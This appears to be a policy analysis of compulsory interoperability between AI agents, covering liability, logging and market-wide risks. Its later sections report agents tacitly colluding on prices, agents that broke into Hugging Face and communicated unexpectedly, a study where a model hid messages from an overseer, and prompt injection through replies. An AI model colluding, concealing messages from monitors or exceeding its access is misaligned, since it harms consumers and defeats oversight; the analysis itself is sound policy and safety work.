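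Whether the airline sees the limits also matters. In many legal systems, a person is bound by what her representative does if she gave the other side good reason to believe the representative had authority. An airline that never saw the refund condition can argue that it relied on an agent the customer chose and equipped with her payment details. That argument is much weaker if the airline read the condition in a signed credential. But a credential that shows every limit would also reveal that she would pay €1,500, and the airline might then charge more for the €1,200 seat. A better design would let agent A reveal the refund condition and keep the price limit private.

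Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent acting as a user's delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises one the user already holds. This is a good reason to give agents access, but it helps less once an agent has done something its user never allowed. If an agent books a flight without its user's permission, for example, the same reasoning implies that it had no entitlement to do so, yet the airline has still sold the seat.

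### Revocation and shared records

Revocation lets the traveller withdraw a credential before it expires. If she hears about the dinner at 17:00, she can cancel agent A's authority, and the airline should then reject its request. This works only if the airline checks a list of withdrawn credentials before every sale or the credentials expire soon after they are issued. If credentials last five minutes, agent A can make unwanted purchases for at most five minutes after she cancels, but it must keep requesting new credentials while it works. Neither method undoes a purchase that agent A has already made.

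The Senate draft requires an easy way for users to revoke a delegation, and prompt notice to the platform when they do. The platform "may" then block the agent, but no provision clearly requires it to. The FTC could close this gap in its rules.

A shared record would help more with the refund dispute. Each agent could sign every message and include a digital fingerprint of the message it is answering. If someone later changed a message, it would no longer match the fingerprint in the reply. If the booking agent also had to attach the airline's signed original to its summary, agent A would have proof of both wordings, and provider B couldn't rewrite its log undetected. Lotfi and colleagues propose using the same idea, a signed record of the whole chain, to fix A2A's login flaw.

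Such a record proves who sent which words and in what order, but not that the words were true. It also can't include a message that two dishonest companies agreed to leave out. It collects in one place information that the companies would otherwise hold separately, including the traveller's plans and what provider B pays for its fares. The companies could instead each keep their own messages and share only the fingerprints until a dispute arises, but they would then need a rule on who can demand the full messages.

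### Experiments on finding the agent at fault

Long logs take people many hours to read, so researchers have tested whether a language model can identify the agent that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive" error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The researchers then tested three methods: giving models the whole log at once, giving them one step at a time, and repeatedly asking them which half of the remaining log contained the error.

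The best method identified the agent responsible for the error 53.5% of the time and the step where it occurred 14.2% of the time. Reading everything at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading step by step worked better for finding the error. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later work improved on these results. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had the model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from 16.7% to 47.5% on the automatically built systems in the same dataset, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the hand-built ones. To build its training data, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replayed failed tasks with a step corrected to see whether the result actually changed, and planted errors in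 successful tasks so that the source of the failure was known. A small model trained on this data beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18 percentage points.

These models are all well behind current ones, so the figures probably understate what an investigator could do now. But better models would still face two obstacles. In the experiments, the model reads the whole conversation and sometimes the correct answer to the task. In the refund dispute, provider A has a third of the conversation and no right to see the rest. Replaying the task is harder still, because it would require the same versions of the other companies' agents and the same seats for sale.

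The other obstacle is that causing a loss isn't the same as being legally responsible for it. The airline's agent could have stated the fare rules plainly, the booking agent could have passed on the full wording, and agent A could have opened the rules before spending €1,200. Any of these would have prevented the loss. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the airline's agent is at fault because its step came first. A court would ask what each company had a duty to do, and might well put more blame on provider A, which had promised to look after the traveller.

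### Duties without damages in the AI AGENT Act

American law readily gives effect to agreements made by agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The traveller would therefore struggle to argue that no sale took place. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Perplexity's favour could make her position worse. If an agent is only its user's tool, as the court held for the hacking laws, a seller can argue that she is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The court didn't decide that question, and the argument gets weaker the more an agent decides for itself.

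The Senate draft gives agents duties that resemble those of a trustee. Agent A would have to:

- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to its user, and never benefit at her expense;
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations;
- use her data only for the services she delegated to it;
- keep real-time records of what it does for her, and show them to her on request.

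No contract or consent could waive these duties, so provider A couldn't escape them through its terms of service. A prudent person would probably read the fare rules before spending €1,200 on a ticket that had to be refundable, so agent A may well have broken the first duty.

The record-keeping duty entitles the traveller only to agent A's records, not to the booking agent's or the airline's. Agent A also doesn't have to keep records she has told it to delete, so a traveller who deletes her history for privacy could destroy her own evidence. NIST would also have to identify standards for auditable records, and these might apply more broadly.

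The draft also restricts sub-delegation. Agent A couldn't transfer any authority to another company's agent without the traveller's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and that agent would have to be subject to the same duties. It's unclear whether asking provider B's agent to search for flights transfers any authority. If it does, the traveller might have to approve provider B by name, or approving "travel booking services" might be enough. Requiring approval by name would protect her from companies she has never heard of, but agent A would have to ask her every time it needed help. In either case, the airline's agent wouldn't have agent A's duties, because it acts for the seller.

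The bill barely addresses compensation. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments only partly fit this case, because the user did authorise a booking.

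The traveller could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't expressly let her sue. The FTC can sometimes seek refunds in court when a company breaks its rules, though it's unlikely to do so over one ticket. A provider is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents and for failing to take reasonable measures against them, so it might not be responsible for a single mistake. The draft would also set up a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The group's remit covers harm to businesses and the government but doesn't mention consumers.

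This silence matters more under a mandate. Companies that connect by choice can agree in advance who is liable, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to cover security, logging, incident notice and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. A platform that must admit every qualifying agent can't refuse the connection if the agent's provider rejects its terms, so the law removes the usual way of allocating losses without replacing it.

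### What EU law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and for the first time it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

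Several of its rules suit agents well. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how other products connected to it could foreseeably affect it, so provider A couldn't defend itself merely by saying that a hostile message came from outside. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This makes it somewhat easier to get logs from the companies that hold them. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it's likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

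But the traveller couldn't recover her €1,200 under the Directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If a message from the booking agent had led agent A to delete her family photographs, she would have a claim. Most of the harm an agent can do to its user when booking and buying is financial, so the EU's strongest liability rule doesn't cover it.

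A mandate would also complicate the Directive's rule on components. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component, including a connected digital service, if the connection was within its control, which includes any connection it authorised or consented to. Provider A chose the booking agent, so it might be liable for that agent. A company that connected only because a law required it to would argue that it never consented, and no court has yet ruled on that argument.

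The AI Act allocates duties between companies differently. It mostly regulates how they build and run AI systems, and it gives injured people no general right to damages. The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that provides the information and technical access it needs to comply. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes one, takes over the maker's duties. High-risk systems must also log events automatically. But the Act's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, not flight booking. Makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, which would help provider A if it rents its model.

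Both sets of rules assume a supply chain, in which parts go into a finished system and one company is responsible for the whole. But agent A and the booking agent are finished products from separate companies, and the two agents exchanged messages for a few minutes.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have helped. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss in countries that allow them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. For a system that isn't high-risk, such as a booking agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of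 agreement. The traveller is left with ordinary contract and negligence law, which vary between member states.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for the developers of AI models. Suppose agent A runs on a rented model that tends to skip the small print. The traveller has no contract with the model's developer, and product liability doesn't cover her kind of loss. Provider A could try to recover money from the developer, but only if its contract allows it.

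### Existing law and UK regulators

Her claim against the airline is the simplest and may be her best. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

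The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provided it. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* dates the guidance to March 9, 2026, and says it is for businesses whose agents interact with customers. The airline's agent, however, dealt with another company's software, which dealt with more software, so the airline could argue that it never misled a consumer. That argument would be unattractive because it would let businesses avoid consumer law by making sure that only machines read their offers. But the guidance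 addresses the simpler case of an agent that interacts with customers.

The CMA coordinates through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office until September 2026). In April the forum warned that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). On October 30 the four regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents. According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement sets out how existing law applies to such agents and how the regulators will work together as their use grows.

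They followed it on November 16 with a letter to ministers that set out what they expect of firms bringing these agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A week later the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer agents in financial services.

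The forum can't enforce any of this. It is a voluntary body that makes no rules and can't direct its members, each of which acts under its own powers (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). A dispute like the traveller's could involve the CMA over the misleading fare, the FCA over the payment and the data protection regulator over the information the agents shared about her.

Data protection law is also hard to apply to shared tasks. It gives most duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, and fewer to a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that different organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which makes these roles much harder to assign. Assigning them is harder still with three agents, because the booking agent may follow agent A's instructions for the search and then decide for itself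 to keep the results.

Richard Nevinson, a data protection official, said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents: accountability can start now, clarity will take longer* that the regulator was making enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at the time, and had opened a six-week call for evidence towards a statutory code on agents. Nevinson is right, and his point rules out the defence that nobody is responsible, which Air Canada tried, but it doesn't help to decide who is at fault when three companies each accept responsibility for their own agent and blame the mistake on another's.

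### Refund first, recover later

EU payment law avoids making the customer choose. Open banking is another interoperability mandate. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, banks must let licensed outside companies start payments from a customer's account at the customer's request, and they can't insist on a contract with the company first. If a payment goes through that the customer didn't authorise, this happens:

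1. The customer reports it to her bank, normally within 13 months.
2. The bank refunds her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities.
3. If the outside company is liable, it must immediately compensate the bank when the bank asks.
4. The outside company has to prove that, for its part of the process, the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and free of technical faults.

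The customer deals with the company she knows, her bank, and the companies that hold the records argue among themselves about who is liable. Outside companies must also carry insurance or a similar guarantee, so the bank has a reasonable chance of getting its money back from a firm it never chose to work with.

The existing rule would protect the traveller if a hijacked agent A paid a thief through an open-banking connection. If agent A had instead operated her banking app through screen automation, the bank would still owe her a refund for an unauthorised payment, but it could accuse her of gross negligence for letting software into the app. The bank might also lack the claim described in step 3, which applies to licensed payment companies.

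The rule doesn't cover the Lisbon booking, because the traveller had authorised agent A to buy a ticket for up to €1,500 and agent A did so. Her complaint is about what she got for the money. A bank can check from its own records whether a customer approved a payment, usually within a day, but whether a ticket was "refundable" depends on messages the bank never saw.

Lawmakers could still use the same structure, with provider A in the bank's place. Provider A would refund the traveller whenever its agent bought something outside her instructions, then recover the money from provider B or the airline if either was at fault. Provider A makes sense in this role because the traveller chose it, it holds the record of what she asked for, and it can decide how carefully its agent reads the small print.

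The cost depends on how often agents go wrong. Suppose a user pays provider A €20 a month and makes ten bookings a year, and each failure costs €1,200. If one booking in a thousand fails, refunds cost an average of €12 per user per year, or 5% of the subscription. If one in a hundred fails, they cost €120, or half the subscription. Provider A would have a strong reason to make its agent more careful, but a start-up might go bankrupt after an unlucky month, before it recovered any money. Some users would also change their minds about a trip and blame the agent, but a signed delegation credential would expose many of these claims because it records what the user asked for.

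It is harder to recover the loss from the provider at fault. If provider A had to prove that the booking agent changed the wording, it would need provider B's log, and without a shared record it would often bear the whole loss. Putting the burden of proof on provider B, as payment law does, would give provider B a reason to keep the airline's signed reply. It would also expose a firm of ten people to claims from the provider of every assistant that uses its agent.

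The UK has tried a cruder solution to a related problem, bank transfer fraud. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to refund customers who are tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving institutions split the cost equally, and nobody has to establish which was more careless. In the Lisbon booking, an equal split would cost provider A, provider B and the airline €400 each. This would be quick and would work even with poor logs. But the airline would keep €800 from selling a seat that its own agent had misdescribed, and a careful booking service would keep paying for other companies' mistakes.

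## Failures that spread among many agents

The refund dispute concerned one ticket and three companies, but when thousands of agents deal with each other, a mistake as small as a dropped phrase can do far more damage, even with no attacker involved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Some of these failures spread through the connections that a mandate would create, but others need no connection, so closing a system does little to prevent them.

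### Errors that cascade

Suppose an airline's agent wrongly reports Wednesday's late flight to Lisbon as cancelled. Acting sensibly on the information they receive, booking agents move their customers to Thursday and hotel agents release Wednesday's rooms to other guests. By the time the airline corrects the report, the rooms are gone.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of how facts are lost along a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered the questions using only the new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the surviving facts at each step. Both models came from OpenAI and are now very old, and asking for a humorous rewrite makes changes more likely. Current models would surely lose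 less, but even a 1% loss per step adds up to about 8% after eight steps.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why nobody catches such errors. Agents often lose track of the overall goal, so they pass on work without checking it against what the user wanted. Agents that run on the same model also share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other. This favours interoperability, since provider B's agent might notice a mistake that all of provider A's agents would miss, but only if it has something to check the message against.

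Errors can also grow as agents react to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove the asking price of a biology textbook to $24 million by repeatedly responding to each other's prices. That was harmless, but the "flash crash" of May 2010 wiped about $1 trillion off US shares in 15 minutes. Later research found that high-speed trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

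### Prices that rise without an agreement

Two Lisbon hotels use agents that check each other's rates every minute. If one cuts its price, the other matches it at once, so neither gains from cutting. Both agents therefore leave prices high, colluding without exchanging a message.

Something like this seems to have happened at German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that margins did not rise where only one station had adopted the software.

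Lee tested whether agents still collude when they run on different companies' models. Four firms sold similar products that cost 1 unit to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 2.05. If the others charged 2.05, a firm could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round by cutting its price to 1.50. Each firm's agent ran on the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. It saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could leave itself short notes, but couldn't communicate with the others. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. Eight combinations are shown here, with 0% meaning competitive profit and 100% meaning monopoly profit.

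| Models setting the prices | Extra monopoly profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT firms did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which is worse for everyone than a cartel. Across all the combinations, firms captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Which models were in a market mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle at high prices. Only the market with one firm per model came close to competitive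 prices, and even there the strength of the evidence depends on the statistical test used.

Lee also summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues with pairs of agents based on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

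Other differences between agents seem to matter more than the provider. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments with agents based only on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-run profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one valued only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference. With five sellers, prices were only 3% above the competitive level.

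A mandate could therefore push prices up or down. It might bring in more sellers, which makes collusion harder to sustain. But if it gave every agent the same market data, it would remove one of the differences that kept prices down. Closed systems wouldn't prevent collusion, because the agents in these experiments only needed to see each other's prices to collude.

### Many agents making the same mistake

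A popular model could misread a storm warning as the closure of Lisbon airport. A million assistants that run on it would then rebook their users to Porto within the same minute, and the last seats would sell for very high prices. This could happen even if the assistants didn't communicate and belonged to a hundred companies that all rent the same model.

If agents make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of agents grows. Shared mistakes don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the variance of the average error as

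ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error, ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, and *N* is the number of agents. The second term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but the first stays. In their data σ² was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so adding more models could at best halve the variance.

Those figures come from a test in which seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the rest was for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, which suggests that mixing models from different providers would give less protection than hoped.

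The second finding is weak, though. Their list has eight models, two from each of four companies, and the test used seven, so only three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which traced shared errors partly to shared architecture. Using several providers probably helps somewhat, but their models' errors shouldn't be treated as independent.

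Ross and colleagues also simulated a stock market, using one model family at a time, so these results don't cover markets that mix model families. When the agents had accurate information, prices followed the stock's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. Then every agent received the same false commentary, claiming that the stock's stated value was 25–30% too high. In an all-AI market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

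*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to calculate how much capital a group of 256 agents needs to cover rare large losses. The group needs $153 per agent if the agents are independent and $782 per agent if they share a base model.

Agents from different providers can also share a bad habit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated open market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which any customer's agent could find and contact any business's agent. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Customers wanted particular items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The researchers reported results for each model separately, not for markets that mix providers.

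Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The reported advantage of being first was 10 to 30 times, although the least biased result was 60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

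These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may wait and compare. If they don't, a mandate that lets agent A reach a hundred booking agents will mostly benefit whichever one answers fastest. Switching to another provider's assistant wouldn't help the traveller if that assistant doesn't wait and compare either.

### Coordination nobody approved

A group of agents can also end up pursuing a goal that none of their owners chose. In a hypothetical example from Hammond and colleagues, a social network runs several moderation bots. Some try to increase engagement and others filter out unwanted posts, and together they gradually shift users' political views. As of early 2025, the researchers knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective that posed an obvious risk.

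OpenAI says its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was unintended and that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways as early as May. All the agents were OpenAI's own, so the incident shows that coordination can fail inside one company, but it doesn't show that interoperability caused the failure.

Monitoring agents' messages may not be enough to catch failures that spread among them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one copy of a model had to hide a message from an equally capable overseer while another copy decoded it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. The models were told to hide messages, so the experiment tested whether they could, not whether they would choose to.

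### The case for containment

If a company's agents deal only with each other, an error among them stays within that company's system. The company also holds all the logs and can switch off all the agents. In an open network, each company sees only its own part, and stopping a failure may require several companies to act within minutes. A legal duty to stay connected could make a company hesitate to cut off a partner, since it might have to justify the decision later.

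In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade. Its boundary is "permeable" to the extent that events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident, in which something like the flash crash could spill over into ordinary life. They would reduce permeability with guardrails, such as partly separate markets or a special agent currency that can be exchanged for real money only under human oversight. But they don't want to seal the boundary completely, because an agent economy that never affects the human one would be useless.

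Their argument supports closed systems less than it seems to, because permeability, as they define it, concerns the boundary between agents and the human economy, not the boundary between providers. A closed system that books real flights with real money is very permeable. If fifty companies connected their agents in a test market with play money, no traveller would lose a seat when something went wrong there.

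They also point out that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. A cautious company that isolates its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law could solve this by setting common limits, but an interoperability mandate without them would push every company towards more connection.

### The reply: closed systems concentrate failures and hide them

A failure in a closed system reaches everyone who uses the system and nobody else. This containment protects few people if most people use the system, and three companies already dominate the market for agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that dependence on a few model and cloud providers creates single points of failure. The provider of a closed system can also see a failure and decide not to tell anyone.

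Suppose there are five systems, and each has a 10% chance per year of starting a failure that hits all its users.

| Arrangement | Average share of users hit per year | Chance of a year in which at least 80% are hit |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal closed systems, independent failures | 10% | 0.05% |
| One closed system with 80% of users, four with 5% each | 10% | 10% |
| Five equal closed systems that always fail together because they share a model | 10% | 10% |
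| Five equal systems, connected so that every failure spreads everywhere | 41% | 41% |

Containment works very well in the first row, but only because that row has five companies of similar size whose models fail independently. Today's market looks more like the second and third rows. The last row is too pessimistic about open networks because it assumes nobody checks anything. If each system blocked nine out of ten failures arriving directly from any other, the average share hit would be about 14%. The comparison therefore depends on how often failures cross from one company's agents to another's, and how often separate systems fail together without contact.

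### What a regulator would need to measure

A regulator could estimate how often different agents fail together by giving the leading ones the same difficult tasks and recording when they make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues call for audits of this kind, alongside the usual tests of single models. The regulator would also need to know which model each agent runs on, since many brands may use the same one.

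Measuring how often failures cross between companies is harder. Researchers could plant the same harmless error in a simulated market twice, once with the providers' agents kept apart and once with them connected, and compare how many users the error reached and how long it took to stop. *Magentic Marketplace* is open source and accepts agents of different designs, so they could build on it. They would need to repeat the test with different mixes of models, because Lee's results show that results from one mix poorly predict those from another.

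Simulations would miss much of what happens in real markets, so the regulator would also need incident reports. These would have to include failures that a company contained and the number of tasks its agents handled. Otherwise closed systems would look safer than they are, because at least two companies can report a failure that crosses between them, while a failure inside one company may never become public. For failures that cross between companies, the regulator would need matching logs from every company involved. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single party may be able to see the whole state of such a system, and that would include the regulator unless the law gave it access.

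## How an agent-to-agent duty could be designed, and the alternatives

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a law or bill that would require agents from different providers to accept each other's messages or tasks, so no regulator has yet had to trace failures through a compulsory network of agents.

In the EU and the United States, something like an agent-to-agent duty could arise only as a side effect, if a designated virtual assistant had to share a "feature" or a large chatbot had to admit a user's agent. Congress's other new proposal on agents, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

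China has gone furthest towards a common system. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government agencies issued guidelines on May 8. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, the guidelines promote a national Agent Interconnection Protocol but only "encourage" companies to follow the relevant standards. They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and those standards could one day include a duty to connect.

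The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains a seven-part national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, which more than 70 companies helped to write. Registration services give each agent a unique identity code, and agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The prefix GB/Z marks the standard as guidance, so every airline could still refuse to deal with a Chinese booking agent that has an identity code, a published description and a directory listing.

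### Whom to bind

Suppose a market has three large providers and 1,000 small ones. If every provider had to accept requests from every other, the law would create about a million duties (1,003 × 1,002). If only the three large providers had to accept them, the law would create 3,006 (3 × 1,002). Because three companies dominate the market for agents, the narrower duty would still affect most users, and it would leave small firms free to choose their partners.

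But the narrower duty would do little for a new assistant. Provider B could offer its flight searches to the leading assistants, while a start-up's assistant would have no right to a reply from provider B or the airline. If the aim is an open market in which any assistant can deal with any business, the duty has to cover businesses too.

EU lawyers also disagree about whether the DMA can cover even the largest agents. *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (Göhsl, 2025) argues that a standalone shopping agent fits none of the Act's categories. An online marketplace has contracts with both buyers and sellers, but an agent acts only for the buyer and can order from shops it has no contract with. Göhsl would add a general definition of core platform services, or let the Commission extend the list of these services without a full new law. Bostoen and Krämer think the "virtual assistant" category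 is adequate for now.

One compromise would be reciprocity, under which a company that claims access must also grant it. Provider B could opt out, or it could require a large assistant to do work for it and, in return, accept requests from other qualifying assistants. This would exempt firms that don't want to take part, but it would also deter some of the small firms the duty was meant to help.

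### Which functions to open

A short list of required functions is easier to enforce. A law could require only discovery and messages, so that outside agents could find the airline's agent and get an answer. A regulator could test that quickly. But, as with a duty copied from messaging, the airline's agent could comply by answering "rejected" to every request.

Adding task handover would fix this, but the law would then have to specify when a company may decline work, since an airline can't sell seats it doesn't have. The law could do this by requiring equal treatment. If the airline's agent accepts bookings from the airline's own app or a favoured partner, it would have to accept them from other qualifying agents on the same terms.

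Discovery raises a different problem, because an assistant has to choose which other agents to use. Bostoen and Krämer point out that under the DMA even a designated assistant wouldn't have to let users choose which agents it calls on by default. They aren't very worried, because making users assemble their own set of agents would quickly become complicated. The Act's ban on favouring one's own services in rankings may be more useful. The Act's definition of ranking covers a service that presents only one result, so the ban could apply to an assistant that always picks its owner's booking agent. Proving favouritism would be hard, since nobody can fully explain how a neural network made its choice.

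The duty could exclude payment, because payment has its own licences and laws. However, an assistant that can arrange a trip but not pay for it loses much of its appeal, especially if the incumbent's assistant can do both.

### Naming a protocol or an outcome

A law that names a protocol lets a small provider write one connector and lets a regulator test it. The EU did this for chargers by requiring most new phones sold there since December 2024 to have a USB-C port. The Commission can update the technical standard without a new law.

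Agent protocols, though, change much faster than phone connectors, which change about once a decade. There is also no agreed standard for a mandate to name. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says that MCP and A2A have produced no consensus, even though Huawei and Tencent use A2A. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, in which gateways connect agents according to what a request means as well as where it is addressed. In May it was still an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless renewed.

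A law that requires only an outcome avoids this problem but lets the large company choose the interface, and it may choose an awkward one. The best arrangement is probably for the law to set the outcome and a standards body to keep a list of accepted protocols, much as the U.S. Senate draft would have NIST do. The list would need at least one protocol that everybody must support. Otherwise two companies could both comply and still be unable to exchange a message.

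### Whether users must opt in

An opt-in would keep the traveller's plans from companies she doesn't know, but having to approve each one by name would constantly interrupt her. A provider that dislikes competition could also word the request for approval to frighten her.

Consent by category seems better than asking the user every time or never asking. A traveler could allow any certified booking agent to see her dates and destination, set a spending limit, and require her agent to ask before it shares anything else. This works only for her side of the exchange, because the airline's agent has no user to ask. The law would have to decide for the airline.

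### Opening access in stages

A duty could begin with information and end with payments. For the Lisbon trip, the stages might be these:

| Stage | What an outside agent could request | What its provider would have to show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timetables and public fares | A verified identity |
| 2 | An offer based on the traveller's details | Proof that she authorised the request |
| 3 | A held seat, or a booking with free cancellation | Tested limits and a signed record of messages |
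| 4 | A payment or another step that can't be undone | Insurance and a rule on who refunds her |

Suppose, as before, that 1% of outside agents are hostile and 1% of their attacks succeed. If a successful attack costs €5 at stage 1 and €1,500 at stage 4, the average loss per thousand contacts is €0.50 at stage 1 and €150 at stage 4. Starting with stage 1 would let regulators measure the real attack rate while mistakes cost little.

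The calculation holds only if a stage-1 message can cause no more damage than the amount assumed for stage 1. A reply about timetables can carry a prompt injection, and if the agent reading it can also access the traveller's bank account, the loss could be €1,500. The receiving provider would have to handle such replies in a part of its agent that has no access to money or private files.

Staging has precedents. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a company that only reads account data has to register and carry insurance, while one that starts payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in initial capital. The U.S. Senate draft would let the FTC set the scope of an agent's access for particular commercial settings, based on the risks to privacy, money and personal safety. China's guidelines, in the Sinocism translation, call for introducing agents "proceeding from the easy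 to the difficult".

The main objection to introducing the duty in stages is that an incumbent has a commercial reason to delay the last stage, where most of the profit is, and could argue for years that nobody is ready for it. A fixed date for each stage would help, with the regulator able to postpone it only by publishing evidence of harm.

### When to act

ICLE sums up the dilemma as the need to "act early, but not too early". Earlier interoperability rules support both worries.

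In 1988 the US government chose OSI, a set of official international protocols, as its networking standard, and from 1990 federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networks. Suppliers were slow to produce good OSI products, while the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, already worked. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

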